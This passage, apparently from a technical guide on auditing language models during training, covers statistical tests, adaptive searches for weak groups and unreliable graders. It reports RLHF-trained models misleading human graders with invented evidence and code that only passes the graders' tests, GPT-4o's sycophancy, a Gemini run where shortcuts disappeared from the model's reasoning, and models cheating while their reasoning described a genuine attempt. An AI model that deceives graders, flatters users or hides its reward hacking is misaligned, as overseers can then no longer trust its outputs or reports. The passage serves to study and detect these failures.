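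A statistical model predicted the next failure fairly well from earlier measurements, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its strongest predictor was a high judge score at the previous checkpoint. Noise would produce this pattern too, because a score that is high by luck usually falls at the next checkpoint.

Raising the minimum change to 0.2 points cut the prompt-level failures from 127 to 86 and removed all four checkpoint-level ones. The averages look even less sensitive at this threshold, which is expected because an average over 64 prompts moves less than a single response does. The higher threshold also filters out little of the judge's noise, because the judge's scores mostly change by half a point or a whole point. So the study shows that averages and individual prompts can disagree, but not how often averages miss real damage.

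The running example has the same problem if an auditor reads too much into single prompts. With a healthy win rate of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.5 between a prompt's labels at two checkpoints, about 12 prompts in 100 change from a win to a loss between one audit and the next. Grading the output again, or sampling several outputs for the same prompt, can help distinguish a real failure from chance.

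### Searching for the weakest group

Separate charts require the auditor to define the groups in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the auditor search for groups on which the system scores poorly, using each label to decide what to grade next. The null hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum score q on every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs.

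The test is a series of bets, as in the section on e-processes. If every group meets the minimum, no bet against any group has a favourable expected payoff. This holds even if the auditor uses earlier labels to choose the group, so the auditor doesn't need to divide the error limit among groups. However, the auditor may use many labels on groups that meet the minimum before finding one that doesn't.

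In the experiments, the auditor was a program that trained neural networks to predict each input's score and sampled next from the inputs with the worst predicted scores. The most powerful version of the test started new bets over time, like an e-detector, because the program needed some labels to find a weak group before it could bet well.

One experiment used a language-model system that extracts facts such as housing problems and substance use from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement across the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. If the minimum is 83%, the average passes even though the weakest category falls 25 points short. The sampling program learned to sample the weakest categories most often, although it never saw the category labels.

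Such a test can need very few labels once the auditor finds the right group. If the minimum agreement is 83% and a category has 58%, a well-chosen bet adds about 0.17 to the log wealth per label and reaches ln 20 after about 17 labels. In simulations on science questions with a planted weakness in chemistry, an auditor that knew chemistry was the weak category needed between 15 and 25 labels.

Passing an audit is harder to interpret than failing one. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues also test the opposing hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a weak group, and prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the planned search budget runs out. In the simulations, audits that used ordinary stratified sampling often missed the planted weakness and passed the faulty system. A pass therefore means only that this particular search found no weak group, which can easily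 happen when the search is weak.

These experiments tested fixed systems, but in a training run the auditor would have to start new bets as the model changed. The auditor could reserve perhaps 20 of the 100 labels for the search. Those 20 should stay out of the average because the auditor chose them for being difficult. The minimum score also has to be below 0.60, because a healthy model that averages 0.60 will score lower on hard topics. When the search finds a weak group, the auditor can grade the same prompts at an earlier checkpoint to see whether training caused the weakness.

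### When the graders are wrong

Graders can recognize rare and local failures if they happen to see them. A more serious problem is that graders may approve of some failures. Reward models learn from human choices, so a model that exploits a reward model's weaknesses may also exploit the same weaknesses in people. When it does, the gold score rises along with the proxy, and no chart of the gold score can detect the failure.

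Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 7-billion-parameter models. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each program. The graders didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The researchers determined which outputs were correct by using answer keys from untimed human readers for the questions and sets of tests for the programs.

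| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. When answering questions, the trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the graders' own simple tests.

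Changes of this size would make a human audit useless for detecting a decline in accuracy. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and graders approve 80% of the correct ones and 41% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 60.5%. If the model later gets every answer wrong and graders approve 65% of wrong answers, the approval rate would rise to 65%, which the audit chart would show as an improvement.

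Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to their first few hundred. The model therefore usually couldn't find the answer, and the reward models didn't see the passage, so the model could increase its reward only by sounding convincing.

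Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the general reward model, with full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. This time correctness rose with the reward. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, correctness was much lower, though it still didn't fall as the reward rose. So it is unclear how much of the original result came from the truncation and how much from the older model. They didn't repeat the human grading or retrain the programming models.

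Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitated graders who have no time to read it. The original human results are still good evidence that people short on time can become worse judges of a model after training. But they don't reliably show how fast this happens in a well-built system, and because they compare only the start and end of training, they don't provide a drift rate for an audit to detect.

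### Favourable metrics and uneasy testers

A commercial example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

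Before the launch, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it. The company noticed the problem within about two days of the full release and began a rollback on April 28.

A larger test would have made this mistake more likely, because users really did like the model and more data would have confirmed the favourable result with more certainty. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, the quantity that had changed.

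The episode doesn't show that a tester's unease should outweigh the numbers. The testers had worried mainly about tone and style and hadn't identified sycophancy, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts before a harmless launch. The episode also involved a single decision about a finished update, so it isn't a test of regular audits during training.

A doubt like this is most useful as a reason to create a new label. Testers who suspect sycophancy could ask the model each question twice, as users who favour opposite sides, and count how often its answer changes to match the user's view. This measure doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answers. The auditor can apply it to saved outputs from earlier checkpoints to see when the behaviour began. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence,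 even when user tests look good.

### Shortcuts that disappeared from the reasoning

A label can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure when training acts on whatever the grader reads. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also acted on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

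During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning.

An auditor who counted admissions of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. But this was one small run that wasn't part of any production model, and the figures don't show that the model was trying to hide anything. Training penalized certain words, and the model used them less. The evidence was still in the solutions, so an audit that graded them directly could have found the increase in shortcuts.

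Avoiding penalties on the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat on their tasks while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve them. A plausible reason is that the penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, even after the actions have changed.

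### Better grades instead of more grades

Collecting more labels does not correct a biased gold standard. If the true win rate is 0.60 and graders overrate the model by 0.10, an audit of 100 labels gives an estimate of about 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.005, but the estimate is still about 0.70.

The anchors described earlier don't solve this problem either. They reveal changes in the graders, but here the graders treat old outputs as they always did, and the new outputs mislead them.

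A developer can instead have experts regrade some of the current outputs, without a tight time limit and without seeing the first grade. The average difference between the two grades estimates the bias, and the auditor can subtract it from the routine win rate, just as prediction-powered inference corrects a proxy. Detecting a new bias of 0.10 within three checkpoints takes roughly 80 regraded outputs per checkpoint, about as many labels as the anchors required. Even so, 50 careful grades may be more useful than another 1,000 quick ones.

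Another approach is to test whether superficial changes affect the grade. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, alter features such as formatting while checking that the meaning stays the same. If the score depends heavily on formatting, a rise in the score may not reflect better content. On 1,200 human-annotated language-model examples, 74% of the cases the method flagged were real gaming, and it found 79% of the real cases. It can't find kinds of gaming that the annotators also missed. An auditor could try the same experiment on human graders by giving half of them plain-text versions of the answers.

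Experts can be fooled too, especially when the model knows more than they do. Where the task allows, it is safer to use checks that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as running a program on hidden tests or looking up every source an answer cites. The hidden tests have to stay out of training, or the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem.
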